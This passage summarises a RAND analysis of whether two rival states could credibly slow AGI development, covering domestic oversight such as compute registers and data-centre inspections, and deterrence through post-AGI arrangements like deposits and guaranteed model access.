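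RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models a related problem, in which two states would each slow down if they could be sure the other had. A government cannot prove to a rival that its AI companies are complying unless it can see what they are doing, so it first needs domestic oversight, such as registers of computing power and inspections of data centres. Once AGI is so close that little time is left to punish cheating, the only arrangements that may still deter it are those that affect what each state receives after AGI arrives. These might include deposits and guaranteed access to the leading model. RAND advises governments to develop such arrangements early, while each side can still punish the other for breaking them.
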